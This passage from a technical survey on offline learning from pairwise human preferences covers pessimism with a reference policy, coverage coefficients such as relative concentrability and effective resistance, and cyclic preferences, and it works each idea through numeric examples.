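Zhu and colleagues also show that no learning method can avoid this dependence on coverage. They consider problems in which the comparator's uncertainty norm, with $v=0$, is at most $\Lambda$. For every method, some such problem has a loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, if $d$ exceeds 6, $\Lambda$ is at least 2 and the log is large enough.

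### Two actions, with and without a reference

Zhu and colleagues explain $v$ with a single context and two actions, which have features $\phi(a_0)=(1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1)=(1,0)$. Every logged pair compares $a_0$ with $a_1$, so every feature difference is $(0,1)$ or its negative, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can estimate the second weight, which is the utility gap between the actions, from the log, but the log contains no information about the first weight, which adds the same amount to both utilities.

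When $\lambda = 0.01$, the diagonal entries of $\Sigma+\lambda I$ are 0.01 and 1.01, and the uncertainty norm of a vector $(w_1,w_2)$ is $\sqrt{w_1^2/0.01 + w_2^2/1.01}$.

| | $v=0$ | $v=\phi(a_1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm for $a_0$ | $\sqrt{100+0.99}\approx 10.05$ | $\sqrt{0.99}\approx 0.995$ |
| Norm for $a_1$ | $\sqrt{100}=10.00$ | $0$ |

With $v=0$, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first weight. But both actions share that weight, so it doesn't affect which is better. With $v=\phi(a_1)$, the shared feature cancels, and the norm for $a_0$ reflects only the uncertainty about the gap.

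With $v=0$, collecting more data cannot shrink the bound to zero. The radius $f$ is at least $C\sqrt\lambda\,B$ and the norm of either action is at least $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so their product is at least $CB$ for every $\lambda$ and $n$. With $v=\phi(a_1)$, the norm stays below 1 and the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

The large penalties at $v=0$ do not make the learner cautious either, because they are nearly equal. The two norms differ by 0.05, and the difference shrinks roughly as $\sqrt\lambda/2$ as $\lambda$ decreases. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy. This is true of the *greedy* policy, which maximises the fitted utility, but it can fail for the pessimistic one. Suppose the estimated gap in favour of $a_0$ is 0.2 and $f=0.3$. With $v=0$, the penalties are about 3.015 and 3, so the learner picks $a_0$, as a greedy learner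 would. With $v=\phi(a_1)$, the score of $a_0$ is $0.2-0.30=-0.10$ and that of $a_1$ is 0, so the learner stays with $a_1$ until it has better evidence.

Adding a third action shows why losing this caution matters. The features are $(1,0,0)$ for $a_1$, $(1,1,0)$ for $a_0$ and $(1,0,1)$ for $a_2$. In a log of 1,000 comparisons, 990 are between $a_0$ and $a_1$, and $a_0$ wins 62% of them, which gives it an estimated lead of 0.5 over $a_1$. The other 10 are between $a_2$ and $a_1$. These two actions are equally good, but $a_2$ happens to win eight of the 10, so its estimated lead over $a_1$ is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. With $\lambda=0.0001$ and $f=0.15$, the results are as follows.

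| | Estimated lead over $a_1$ | Penalty, $v=0$ | Penalty, $v=\phi(a_1)$ | Score, $v=\phi(a_1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 15.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_0$ | 0.50 | 15.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| $a_2$ | 1.39 | 15.07 | 1.49 | −0.11 |

Without subtraction, the thinly measured action gets an extra penalty of only 0.07, far too little to offset its lucky record, so the learner picks it. Subtracting the reference makes its penalty about 1.34 larger than that of $a_0$, and the learner correctly picks $a_0$.

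In effect, $v=0$ is also a reference. It stands for an imaginary action whose features are all 0, so its utility is 0, and none of the comparisons in these examples include it.

### When the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues built a problem to make the greedy policy fail, and in it $v=0$ happens to be the feature vector of a real action. The problem has one context and four actions, with true weights $(-1, 0.1)$ on two features. A third feature is 0 for every action and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. The log contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The table gives uncertainty norms for $n=100$ and negligible $\lambda$.

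| Action | Features | True utility | Norm, $v=\phi(a_3)=0$ | Norm, $v=\phi(a_2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | 10.00 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10.05 |

The best action, $a_4$, never appears in the log. We can still use the log to get a good estimate of how much better $a_4$ is than $a_3$, because $\phi(a_4)-\phi(a_3)$ equals $\phi(a_1)-\phi(a_2)$, the feature difference in 99 of the 100 comparisons.

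The first weight is the weak point because it depends on one label. In that comparison, the worse action, $a_2$, beats $a_3$ with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$. If $a_2$ wins, maximum likelihood pushes the first weight as high as the length limit allows, to about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. Increasing $n$ adds only comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$, so in large logs the average loss settles near 0.27. The earlier bound of 0.1 is lower because its proof is more conservative.

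Suppose the lucky win happens, the fitted weights are $(1.36, 0.1)$, and $f=0.3$. With $v=0$, the pessimistic scores are about −1.6 for $a_1$ and $a_2$, −0.2 for $a_4$, and 0 for $a_3$, so the learner picks $a_3$ and loses 0.1. As $f$ falls with more data, the penalty on $a_4$ drops below its estimated lead over $a_3$, and the learner switches to $a_4$. The penalty on $a_1$ does not shrink in the same way, because its norm grows like $\sqrt n$ while $f$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

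Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The fitted weights converged to the true ones in the norm that $\Sigma$ defines, but the greedy policy still did badly. The pessimistic policy used the same fitted weights, and its loss went towards zero. The error in this norm can shrink while the first weight remains wrong, because the norm averages over logged pairs and only one pair in $n$ involves that weight.

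The choice of reference also matters. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking $v$ to be the most common feature vector in the data, which here is $\phi(a_2)$ because every comparison includes $a_2$. The large norms then move to $a_3$ and $a_4$, as the last column of the table shows. The penalty that protected the learner from one lucky label now rules out both good actions, so the learner loses at least 1 whatever that label is, and would do worse on average than the greedy policy. The next section explains how the choice of reference limits which comparators a learner can match.

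### How general the failure is

The failure depends on the log having only one $a_2$–$a_3$ comparison, however large the log grows. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study logs in which each type of comparison remains a fixed share of the data. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, has no penalty. For any two actions, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of logged feature differences, choosing the weights that give the least noisy estimate. It then limits extreme win rates, converts the rates to log-odds, and sums the log-odds with the same weights. It picks the action that comes out ahead of all others.

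For large enough $n$, its expected loss is at most $\exp(-n/(C'H))$, where $C'$ is a constant and $H$ measures the problem's difficulty. For each inferior action in each context, the noise in its estimated gap to the best action is divided by the square of the true gap, and $H$ is the largest of these ratios. In the four-action problem with 1% of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$, $H$ is about 101 at every log size, so the bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows. With only one such comparison in total, $H$ is about $n$ once the log is large, so the bound stops falling.

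A learner can do without pessimism if the log covers all relevant differences and is large enough for the problem. Chen and Tan require the logged feature differences to span the difference between every two actions in each context. They also prove that if this condition fails, there is a second possible set of true weights, and no algorithm's loss vanishes under both sets. Pessimism with a good reference requires less coverage, only that of the comparator relative to the reference. A language model can give many answers to a prompt, and at least some are likely to be hard to distinguish from the best one with the available data.

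### From a vector to a reference policy

With several contexts, a single feature vector is a poor choice of $v$ for another reason. Suppose half the prompts are about politics and half about poetry, and one feature is 1 for politics and 0 for poetry. Same-prompt comparisons give no information about that feature's weight. Every policy averages 0.5 on the feature, since no policy controls the prompts. A single answer's feature vector has a 0 or a 1 there, so subtracting it leaves ±0.5. At $\lambda=0.01$, this remainder alone makes every policy's uncertainty norm at least 5. If $v$ is instead a policy's average feature vector on the same prompts, the remainder is 0.

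Zhan and colleagues build this into their algorithm, FREEHAND, which subtracts the expected utility of a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The algorithm does not need linear utility. The learner starts from a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\mathcal R = \{r\in\mathcal G : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta\}.$$

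It then returns

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \Big(J(\pi;r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)\Big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the value that $\pi$ would have if $r$ were the true utility. The paper states this for whole sequences of actions, of which a single answer to a prompt is the simplest case.

In the earlier log, 75 of 100 people preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$. With $\zeta=2$, the data allow any utility gap from about 0.65 to 1.58. If utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the set $\mathcal R$ includes $(1.1, 0)$, $(6.1, 5)$ and $(10, 8.9)$. If the true utilities are $(6.1, 5)$, the worst-case utility of $a$, 0.65, is more than 5 too low, and unlimited labels would raise it only to 1.1. The worst-case lead of $a$ over $b$ is also 0.65, but it is only 0.45 too low, and more labels would remove the error. Zhan and colleagues give this as their reason for subtracting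 a reference.

Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the function that turns gaps into win probabilities, so it corresponds to $1/\gamma$. The number $\mathcal N$ counts the meaningfully different sets of predictions the class can make, and its logarithm is roughly $d$ for linear utility. The relative concentrability $C_r$, defined in the next section, measures how well the logged pairs cover the difference between the comparator and the reference.

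The proof has the same structure as the one for linear utility. The true utility is probably in $\mathcal R$, and every member of $\mathcal R$ predicts the gaps between logged pairs accurately on average. The coefficient $C_r$ then bounds the error in the comparator's lead in terms of the error on logged pairs, as the Cauchy–Schwarz step did in the linear proof. The proof assumes that the class contains the true utility, which is a strong requirement for any reward model. Under that assumption, the error goes to zero as the log grows, whereas Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear utility leaves an error that does not vanish.

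### Never worse than the reference

Subtraction has another benefit, which follows directly from the objective. If the learner chose the reference policy itself, the quantity in brackets would be $J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)-J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)=0$ for every $r$. The best score is therefore at least 0. As long as $\mathcal R$ contains the true utility $r^*$,

$$J(\hat\pi;r^*) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r^*) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\hat\pi;r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

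The learned policy is at least as good as the reference, whatever the log's size or coverage, as long as the reference is one of the policies the learner can choose. The score is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference. In the three-action example, $a_0$ has a score of 0.35, so it beats $a_1$ by at least 0.35 if the true weights lie in the ellipsoid.

The guarantee can be weak. If the log is empty and the utility functions are unrestricted, every departure from the reference has a negative worst case, so the learner returns the reference. In the four-action problem with $v=\phi(a_2)$, the learner chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and either choice satisfies the guarantee because $a_2$ is the worst of the four actions.

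This is why Zhan and colleagues recommend that the reference be one of the distributions that produced the logged answers. If a fine-tuned language model wrote those answers, the learned policy should be at least as good as that model by the labellers' standards. The learner can estimate the reference's average utility from the logged answers, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ to the bound.

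### A different reason for the same subtraction

Cheng and colleagues also subtract the value of a reference policy in Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, their 2022 algorithm for data with observed rewards. Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance superficial, because Cheng and colleagues subtract it to get a robustness result. With observed rewards, a learner can bound a policy's value without a reference, but the policy with the best lower bound may still be worse than the one already in use.

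For example, suppose measurements show that action $y$ has a utility of almost exactly 0.3, while the estimate for action $x$ is 1.0, give or take 0.8. The current policy picks each half the time, so its value is 0.65 if the estimate for $x$ is right. A learner that maximises the lower bound on value picks $y$, because its lower bound is 0.3 and that of $x$ is 0.2, and so it gets 0.3. Suppose the learner instead subtracts the current policy's value and maximises the lower bound on the difference. Moving towards $x$ could make things slightly worse and moving towards $y$ could make them much worse, so it leaves the policy unchanged and keeps 0.65.

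Subtracting the reference is optional here, but it protects the learner from being overly cautious. A larger set of plausible utilities makes the learner more likely to stay with the reference, but cannot make it do worse than the reference. Subtraction gives the same protection with comparison data, where the learner also needs it to get a useful bound.

### Making the worst case computable

Finding the exact worst case over $\mathcal R$ is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose to replace the limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty and solve

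$$\max_\pi\min_r\; J(\pi;r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r) - \beta\,\ell(r)$$

by alternating gradient steps. Each step on $r$ lowers the utility of an answer sampled from the current policy, raises that of an answer sampled from the reference, and makes the utility function fit a logged label better.

If we left out $J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r)$ and put no limit on $r$, the minimisation over $r$ could lower the objective without bound. Subtracting a constant from every utility would lower the policy's value by that constant but leave the likelihood unchanged, so there would be no worst case to plan against. With the reference term included, the constant cancels because it lowers the policy's value and the reference's value equally.

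Zhan and colleagues offer this version as a practical substitute, and their theorem does not cover it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for a penalised algorithm of a similar kind, Model-based Conservative Planning. It aims to improve on an arbitrary reference policy in tasks with several steps, where the learner must also estimate how actions change the situation. Instead of the log-likelihood, it penalises the average distance between a candidate's utility gaps and the fitted ones on the logged pairs:

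$$E_1(r) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big|\big[r(\tau_i^1)-r(\tau_i^0)\big] - \big[\hat r(\tau_i^1)-\hat r(\tau_i^0)\big]\Big|,$$

where $\tau_i^0$ and $\tau_i^1$ are the two sequences in the $i$-th comparison. A similar term penalises departures from the fitted model of the environment. The algorithm starts from a uniform policy and alternates between two operations. It finds the utility function and environment model that make the current policy look worst relative to the reference, with the penalties included, and then shifts probability towards actions that do well under them. The output is an even mixture of all the policies along the way.

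Wang and Zhou show that this mixture can match any comparator that the data cover, up to errors that shrink with more data and more iterations. Against the policy that generated the data, their guarantee is slightly weaker than FREEHAND's, since it also allows for such errors. The penalty explains part of this. Leave aside the environment model and suppose that the optimisation is exact. The reference again has a score of at least 0, so the learned policy does too, and putting the true utility into its objective gives

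$$J(\mu_{\text{ref}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lambda_1 E_1(r^*),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the weight of the penalty. The shortfall can be as large as $\lambda_1$ times the average error of the fitted gaps. FREEHAND avoids this because every utility function in $\mathcal R$, including the true one, counts without a penalty.

A small $\lambda_1$ reduces this possible shortfall but lets the search for a worst case depart further from the labels. The theorem sets $\lambda_1$ in proportion to the comparator's concentrability, which generally depends on the unknown true utility, so developers would have to tune $\lambda_1$. The theorem also assumes the algorithm finds the exact worst case at every round, which gradient training of a neural network does not ensure. Wang and Zhou tested the method with real human feedback on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm manipulation,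 and describe its performance as competitive with the best existing offline methods.

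## Measures of coverage relative to a reference

The guarantees for pessimistic learners contain a product of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the second depends on which pairs the log contains. Three common measures of the second term are a linear coefficient, the relative concentrability $C_r$, and a density ratio like the one for reward-labelled data. Each is meant to limit the error in a utility function's estimate of the comparator's lead over the reference when the function predicts the logged utility gaps well.

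### The linear coefficient

For linear utility, the coefficient is the uncertainty norm without $\lambda$, with the reference policy's average features as the reference vector:

$$C_{\text{lin}} = \|\phi(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \phi(\mu_{\text{ref}})\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

If a set of weights has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on the logged gaps, its error in the comparator's lead is at most $C_{\text{lin}}\,\epsilon$. When $\Sigma$ has no inverse, we use the pseudo-inverse $\Sigma^\dagger$, which inverts $\Sigma$ only in the directions that the logged differences span. If the difference between the comparator and the reference lies outside that span, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is infinite.

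In the South African example, the accuracy and advice features give four possible answers:

| Answer | President | Advice | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | right | yes | (1, 1) |
| $b$ | wrong | no | (0, 0) |
| $c$ | right | no | (1, 0) |
| $d$ | wrong | yes | (0, 1) |

Suppose half the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$ and the other half between $c$ and $d$. The logged differences are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so

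$$\Sigma = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and $C_{\text{lin}}$ is the ordinary distance between feature vectors. For $a$ against $b$ it is $\sqrt2$. For $a$ against $c$ it is only 1, although no labeller compared them. The gap between $a$ and $c$ is half the gap between $a$ and $b$ minus half the gap between $c$ and $d$. Halving the two measured gaps also halves their errors, and the errors are independent, so they partly cancel.

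### Relative concentrability

Zhan and colleagues need a measure that also works for neural networks and other nonlinear utility functions. Write $e = r^* - r$ for the error of a candidate utility function $r$. Their coefficient is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal G} \frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}[e(x,a)] - \mathbb E_{b\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,b)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(a,b)\sim\text{log}}\big[(e(x,a)-e(x,b))^2\big]}}\right\},$$

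where the averages also run over contexts. The numerator is the amount by which the candidate underrates the comparator's lead over the reference, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on logged pairs. Candidates that overrate the lead do not count. A pessimistic learner scores the comparator by its worst case, so only candidates that underrate it can loosen the guarantee.

For linear utility, $e(x,a) = (\theta^*-\theta)\cdot\phi(x,a)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

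$$(\theta^*-\theta)\cdot\big(\phi(\pi_{\text{tar}})-\phi(\mu_{\text{ref}})\big) \;\le\; C_{\text{lin}}\,\|\theta^*-\theta\|_\Sigma.$$

The last factor is the denominator of $C_r$ if we average over the pairs in the log, so $C_r \le C_{\text{lin}}$. The two are equal if the class $\mathcal G$ contains all weights close to the true ones, because some small change in the weights then attains the bound. They can differ if the learner has more information about utility, as a later example shows.

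If the comparator and the reference are the same policy, any error a candidate makes in that policy's utility cancels in the subtraction. The numerator is therefore zero for every candidate, so $C_r = 0$ and the comparison requires no data. Zhan and colleagues note that this property is unique to preference feedback.

The coefficient is also small for comparators close to the reference. Suppose the comparator follows some policy $\pi$ 10% of the time and the reference otherwise. Its coefficient is a tenth of the coefficient for $\pi$, but its lead over the reference is also a tenth as large. Switching to this mixture rather than to $\pi$ therefore risks less, but does not make it easier to tell whether $\pi$ is better than the reference.

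### The density ratio and independent pairs

Computing $C_r$ requires a search over utility functions and knowledge of the true one. A simpler bound uses only frequencies. Suppose the log draws its first answer from $\mu_0$ and its second from $\mu_1$, and let

$$C = \max_{x,a}\frac{\pi_{\text{tar}}(a\mid x)}{\mu_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Zhan and colleagues show that $C_r\le\sqrt C$ if the reference is $\mu_1$. They state this for whole sequences of actions, and the same argument works for two answers to a shared prompt. Assume that the prompts in the log have the distribution $\rho$, and let $m(x) = \mathbb E_{b\sim\mu_1}[e(x,b)]$ be a candidate's average error on second answers. Then

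$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}[e(x,a)-m(x)] &\le \sqrt{\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}\big[(e(x,a)-m(x))^2\big]}\\
&\le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\mu_0}\big[(e(x,a)-m(x))^2\big]}\\
&\le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\mu_0,\,b\sim\mu_1}\big[(e(x,a)-e(x,b))^2\big]}.
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the numerator of $C_r$. The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second replaces the comparator's answers with the log's first answers, which introduces a factor of at most $C$. The last uses the rule about averages again, since for a fixed prompt and first answer, $e(x,a)-m(x)$ is the average of $e(x,a)-e(x,b)$ over second answers.

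This last step requires the two answers to be drawn independently given the prompt. Otherwise the second answers paired with $a$ may not have the distribution $\mu_1$, and the average of $e(x,b)$ over them may not be $m(x)$.

Suppose the comparator always gives answer $c$ to a prompt, and $c$ makes up a quarter of the first answers. The ratio is 4, so $C_r$ is at most 2. It equals 2 if the second answer is always $d$ and the class contains every utility function, because then only a quarter of the comparisons provide information about $c$. If both answers come independently and uniformly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the reference is the same uniform distribution, $C_r$ is $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$.

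In real data, the two answers in a pair are often dependent. In some experiments in *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives five answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The answer in the low-scoring position is therefore never the better-scoring of the two, as it sometimes would be with independent draws. If the dependence is milder, so that every pair appears at least $\alpha$ times as often as it would with independent draws, the same proof still gives $C_r\le\sqrt{C/\alpha}$. Zhu and colleagues can allow any joint distribution of pairs because $C_{\text{lin}}$ depends on the pairs themselves rather than on the frequency of each answer.

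The density ratio can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose one model writes the first answer in each comparison, a second model writes the other, and the comparator is the second model. Then $C_r$ is 0, but the density ratio is infinite if the second model gives any answer that the first never gives.

For language models, the ratio is usually very large. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite an RLHF training run in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the initial model's exceeded $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. They also considered using answers from Gemma-7B-it to train Gemma-2B-it. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two models on 15,000 prompts was 456.4, and this divergence is the average logarithm of such a ratio. They conclude that coverage is probably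 too poor to learn the best policy from a fixed log.

These figures show that the density ratio gives no useful guarantee, but we can infer less from them about $C_r$. If a policy words answer $a$ in a way that no logged answer does, its density ratio is infinite, but $C_{\text{lin}}$ does not change if the new wording has the same features. How well a log covers a language model's long answers therefore depends on whether features learned from some answers predict labellers' preferences about others, which we cannot determine from the probabilities of whole answers.

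### Effective resistance

With a single context and one-hot features, the squared linear coefficient between two actions has a physical interpretation. Treat each action as a junction in an electrical network, and join any two compared actions with a wire whose conductance is their share of the comparisons. Conductance is the inverse of resistance, so pairs with more comparisons have less resistance between them. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, defines the *effective resistance* between actions $k$ and $l$ as

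$$\Omega_{k,l} = (\mathbf 1_k-\mathbf 1_l)^\top L^\dagger\,(\mathbf 1_k-\mathbf 1_l),$$

where $\mathbf 1_k$ is the one-hot vector for $k$ and $L$ is the graph Laplacian. This is the voltage difference that appears when one unit of current enters at $k$ and leaves at $l$. Since $\Sigma = L$ in this case, $C_{\text{lin}} = \sqrt{\Omega_{k,l}}$ for comparator $k$ and reference $l$.

Resistances in series add up. For parallel routes, we add the conductances instead. Suppose a log has 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 10 of B with C, for a total of 1,010. The resistance is $1010/1000 = 1.01$ between A and B, and $1010/10 = 101$ between B and C. The resistance between A and C is therefore 102.01, almost all of which comes from the link with only 10 comparisons. This gives a $C_{\text{lin}}$ of 10.1.

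| A–B | B–C | A–C | $C_{\text{lin}}$ for A against C | $C_{\text{lin}}/\sqrt n$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10.1 | 0.318 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 14.2 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 0.224 |

In the second row, the coefficient gets worse even though the log has only grown, because B–C comparisons are now a smaller share of it. The guarantee depends on $C_{\text{lin}}/\sqrt n$, which barely changes. If the three answers are nearly equal in utility, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C is about twice the number in the last column. With the first log it is 0.64, so the learner could easily mistake an even match for one that A wins 65% of the time. With the same log, the standard error for the gap between A and B is about 0.06. This difference in precision depends on the choice of reference and can't be inferred from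 the fact that A appears in 99% of the comparisons.

Many low-conductance routes between two answers can make up for the lack of a high-conductance one. Suppose labellers compare every pair among 100 answers once. Between any two answers there is one direct wire with conductance 1, counting comparisons instead of shares, and 98 two-step routes with conductance 1/2 each. The total is 50, so if all the answers are about equally good, each gap can be estimated as precisely as it would be from 50 direct comparisons of that pair. If items stand in a line and labellers compare only those within $r$ places of each other, Chen finds that distant items are almost as easy to compare as neighbours once $r$ is around the square root of the number of items, which is about 100 places for 10,000 items.

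Effective resistance appears in guarantees, and it also describes the actual error of an estimator. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied graphs with many comparisons on every edge. They gave an algorithm whose relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and proved that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Their approach converts the win rate on each edge into log-odds. Chen points out that this limits its practical use, because with one comparison per pair, as in most language-model logs, every win rate is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite.

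Chen shows that maximum likelihood avoids this conversion. With enough samples, its error for every pair of items is about the square root of their effective resistance. The conductance of an edge is the number of comparisons times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win probability, so lopsided pairs again count for less. If the better answer wins 99% of the time, 1,000 comparisons give about as much information as 40 comparisons of an evenly matched pair. The error matches a general lower bound for unbiased estimators up to logarithms, smaller residual terms and a factor of about $\sqrt{\kappa_E}$. Here $\ln\kappa_E$ is the largest utility gap on any compared pair, so gaps between items that nobody compared do not affect this factor. The constant $\gamma$ in Zhu and colleagues' radius, by contrast, depends on the largest gap the model permits anywhere. Maximum likelihood can therefore estimate a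 large gap through a chain of close matches much more accurately than their bound suggests.

### Which comparators are within reach

Suppose again that half the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$ and half are between $c$ and $d$, but that the learner has no features linking the four answers. The utility gap between $a$ and $c$ is then unidentified, because the comparison graph has two separate groups. Coverage measured by counting appearances is still the best possible, since each answer makes up a quarter of the log and no other distribution over four answers has a smaller worst-case density ratio.

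With $d$ as the reference, a learner can match $c$. The wire between $c$ and $d$ has conductance 1/2 and resistance 2, so the coefficient is $\sqrt2$. With $a$ as the reference, the coefficient for $c$ is infinite, even though the log, the comparator and the unknown utilities are the same.

Suppose instead the reference is the data average, which gives each answer a probability of 1/4. Adding a constant to the utilities of $c$ and $d$ doesn't change any logged probability, but it raises the value of always choosing $c$ by the full constant and the reference's value by only half of it, so the coefficient for $c$ is again infinite. The learner can match only comparators that put half their weight on each group. One that gives $a$ and $c$ probability 1/2 each has a coefficient of 1/2.

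This example also shows how the density-ratio bound fails for dependent pairs. If the order within each pair is random, both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are uniform, and the ratio for $c$ is 4. The bound would give a coefficient of at most 2, and the coefficient would be 1.22 if the pairs were independent with the same frequencies. The actual coefficient is infinite because $c$ only appears with $d$.

The table shows the best value the learner can be sure to match as the log grows. The utilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1, 0, 3 and 2 in one case and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the other, and both cases produce the same labels.

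| Reference | Comparators within reach | Best value, $c$ and $d$ better | Best value, $a$ and $b$ better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $d$ | mixtures of $c$ and $d$ | 3 | 1 |
| $a$ | mixtures of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 3 |
| data average | half the weight on each group | 2 | 2 |

No reference is best in both cases, and the log is not enough to determine which case holds. The data average is a hedge that guarantees an improvement within each group but rules out matching the best answer.

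For any log without shared features, the comparisons identify a comparator's utility difference from the reference if, in each context, both policies give every connected group of answers the same total probability. This is because the null space of the Laplacian consists of constants added to the utilities of each group, and such a constant cancels from the difference only if both policies give that group the same total probability.

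Several natural references therefore cover the same comparators. Zhan and colleagues suggest using the first or second answers in the log. Rashidinejad and Tian, whose guarantee allows dependent pairs, suggest the winning answers because this choice tends to make the coefficient small. Every comparison contributes one first answer, one second answer and one winner, all from the same group, so the three distributions give each group the same weight. Their coefficients can still differ. If $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ beats $d$, each 73% of the time, the distribution of winners is already closer to the better answers, so using it as the reference lowers the coefficient for the even mixture of $a$ and $c$ from 0.5 to about 0.27.

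This matters for language models because each prompt in a typical log has only one pair of answers. With any of these references, comparisons alone allow the learner to match a policy that picks the better of the two logged answers. Doing better requires assumptions about utility. In the South African example, the two features connect the groups, which lowers the coefficient for $c$ against $a$ from infinity to 1.

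Limits on utility can sometimes help too. Suppose utilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the true values for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0, 1, 1 and 0. With unlimited labels, the learner would find a gap of 1 within each pair. Only the values 0 and 1 are that far apart, so it could work out all four utilities. Here $C_{\text{lin}}$ for $c$ against $a$ is infinite but $C_r$ is 2. If the true gaps were 0.9 instead, each pair could shift by up to 0.1 without affecting any label, and $C_r$ could be infinite even though the estimate of $c$'s lead over $a$ could be wrong by at most 0.2. An infinite coefficient means that more of the same data will not remove the error, but the error may still be small.

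### Preferences without a utility

So far, every measure of coverage has assumed that labels come from a utility function. Ye and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any probability $P(x,a,b)$ that $a$ beats $b$, as long as $P(x,a,b) = 1-P(x,b,a)$. They cite evidence that an individual's choices can be cyclic, and argue that cycles are more likely when labels combine the judgments of different groups.

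For example, a third of labellers might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. No utility function fits this. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around a cycle must sum to zero, but here they sum to $3\ln2\approx2.08$. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same utility and predicts that each answer wins half of its comparisons.

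It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice. Ye and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with labellers only about 70% of the time, but noise alone could explain this, since labellers who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly in an earlier example picked the better answer about 73% of the time. They also trained a reward model and a model that reads both answers together on the same data. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test of how well models predict which answer is better, the model that reads both answers scored 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% with Gemma 2B, and 94.8% against 87.8% with Llama 3 8B. On the other categories the two were within two points of each other. The gap on reasoning questions could be because a model that sees both answers can check one against the other, which would help even if preferences had no cycles.

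Without a utility, a policy can only be judged against another policy. If a policy always gives A, it wins two times out of three against B but only one time out of three against C. Ye and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. (Their objective also penalises both policies for departing from an anchor policy.) In the three-answer cycle, the best policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half its matches against any opponent. When both players use this policy, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

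#### Unilateral coverage

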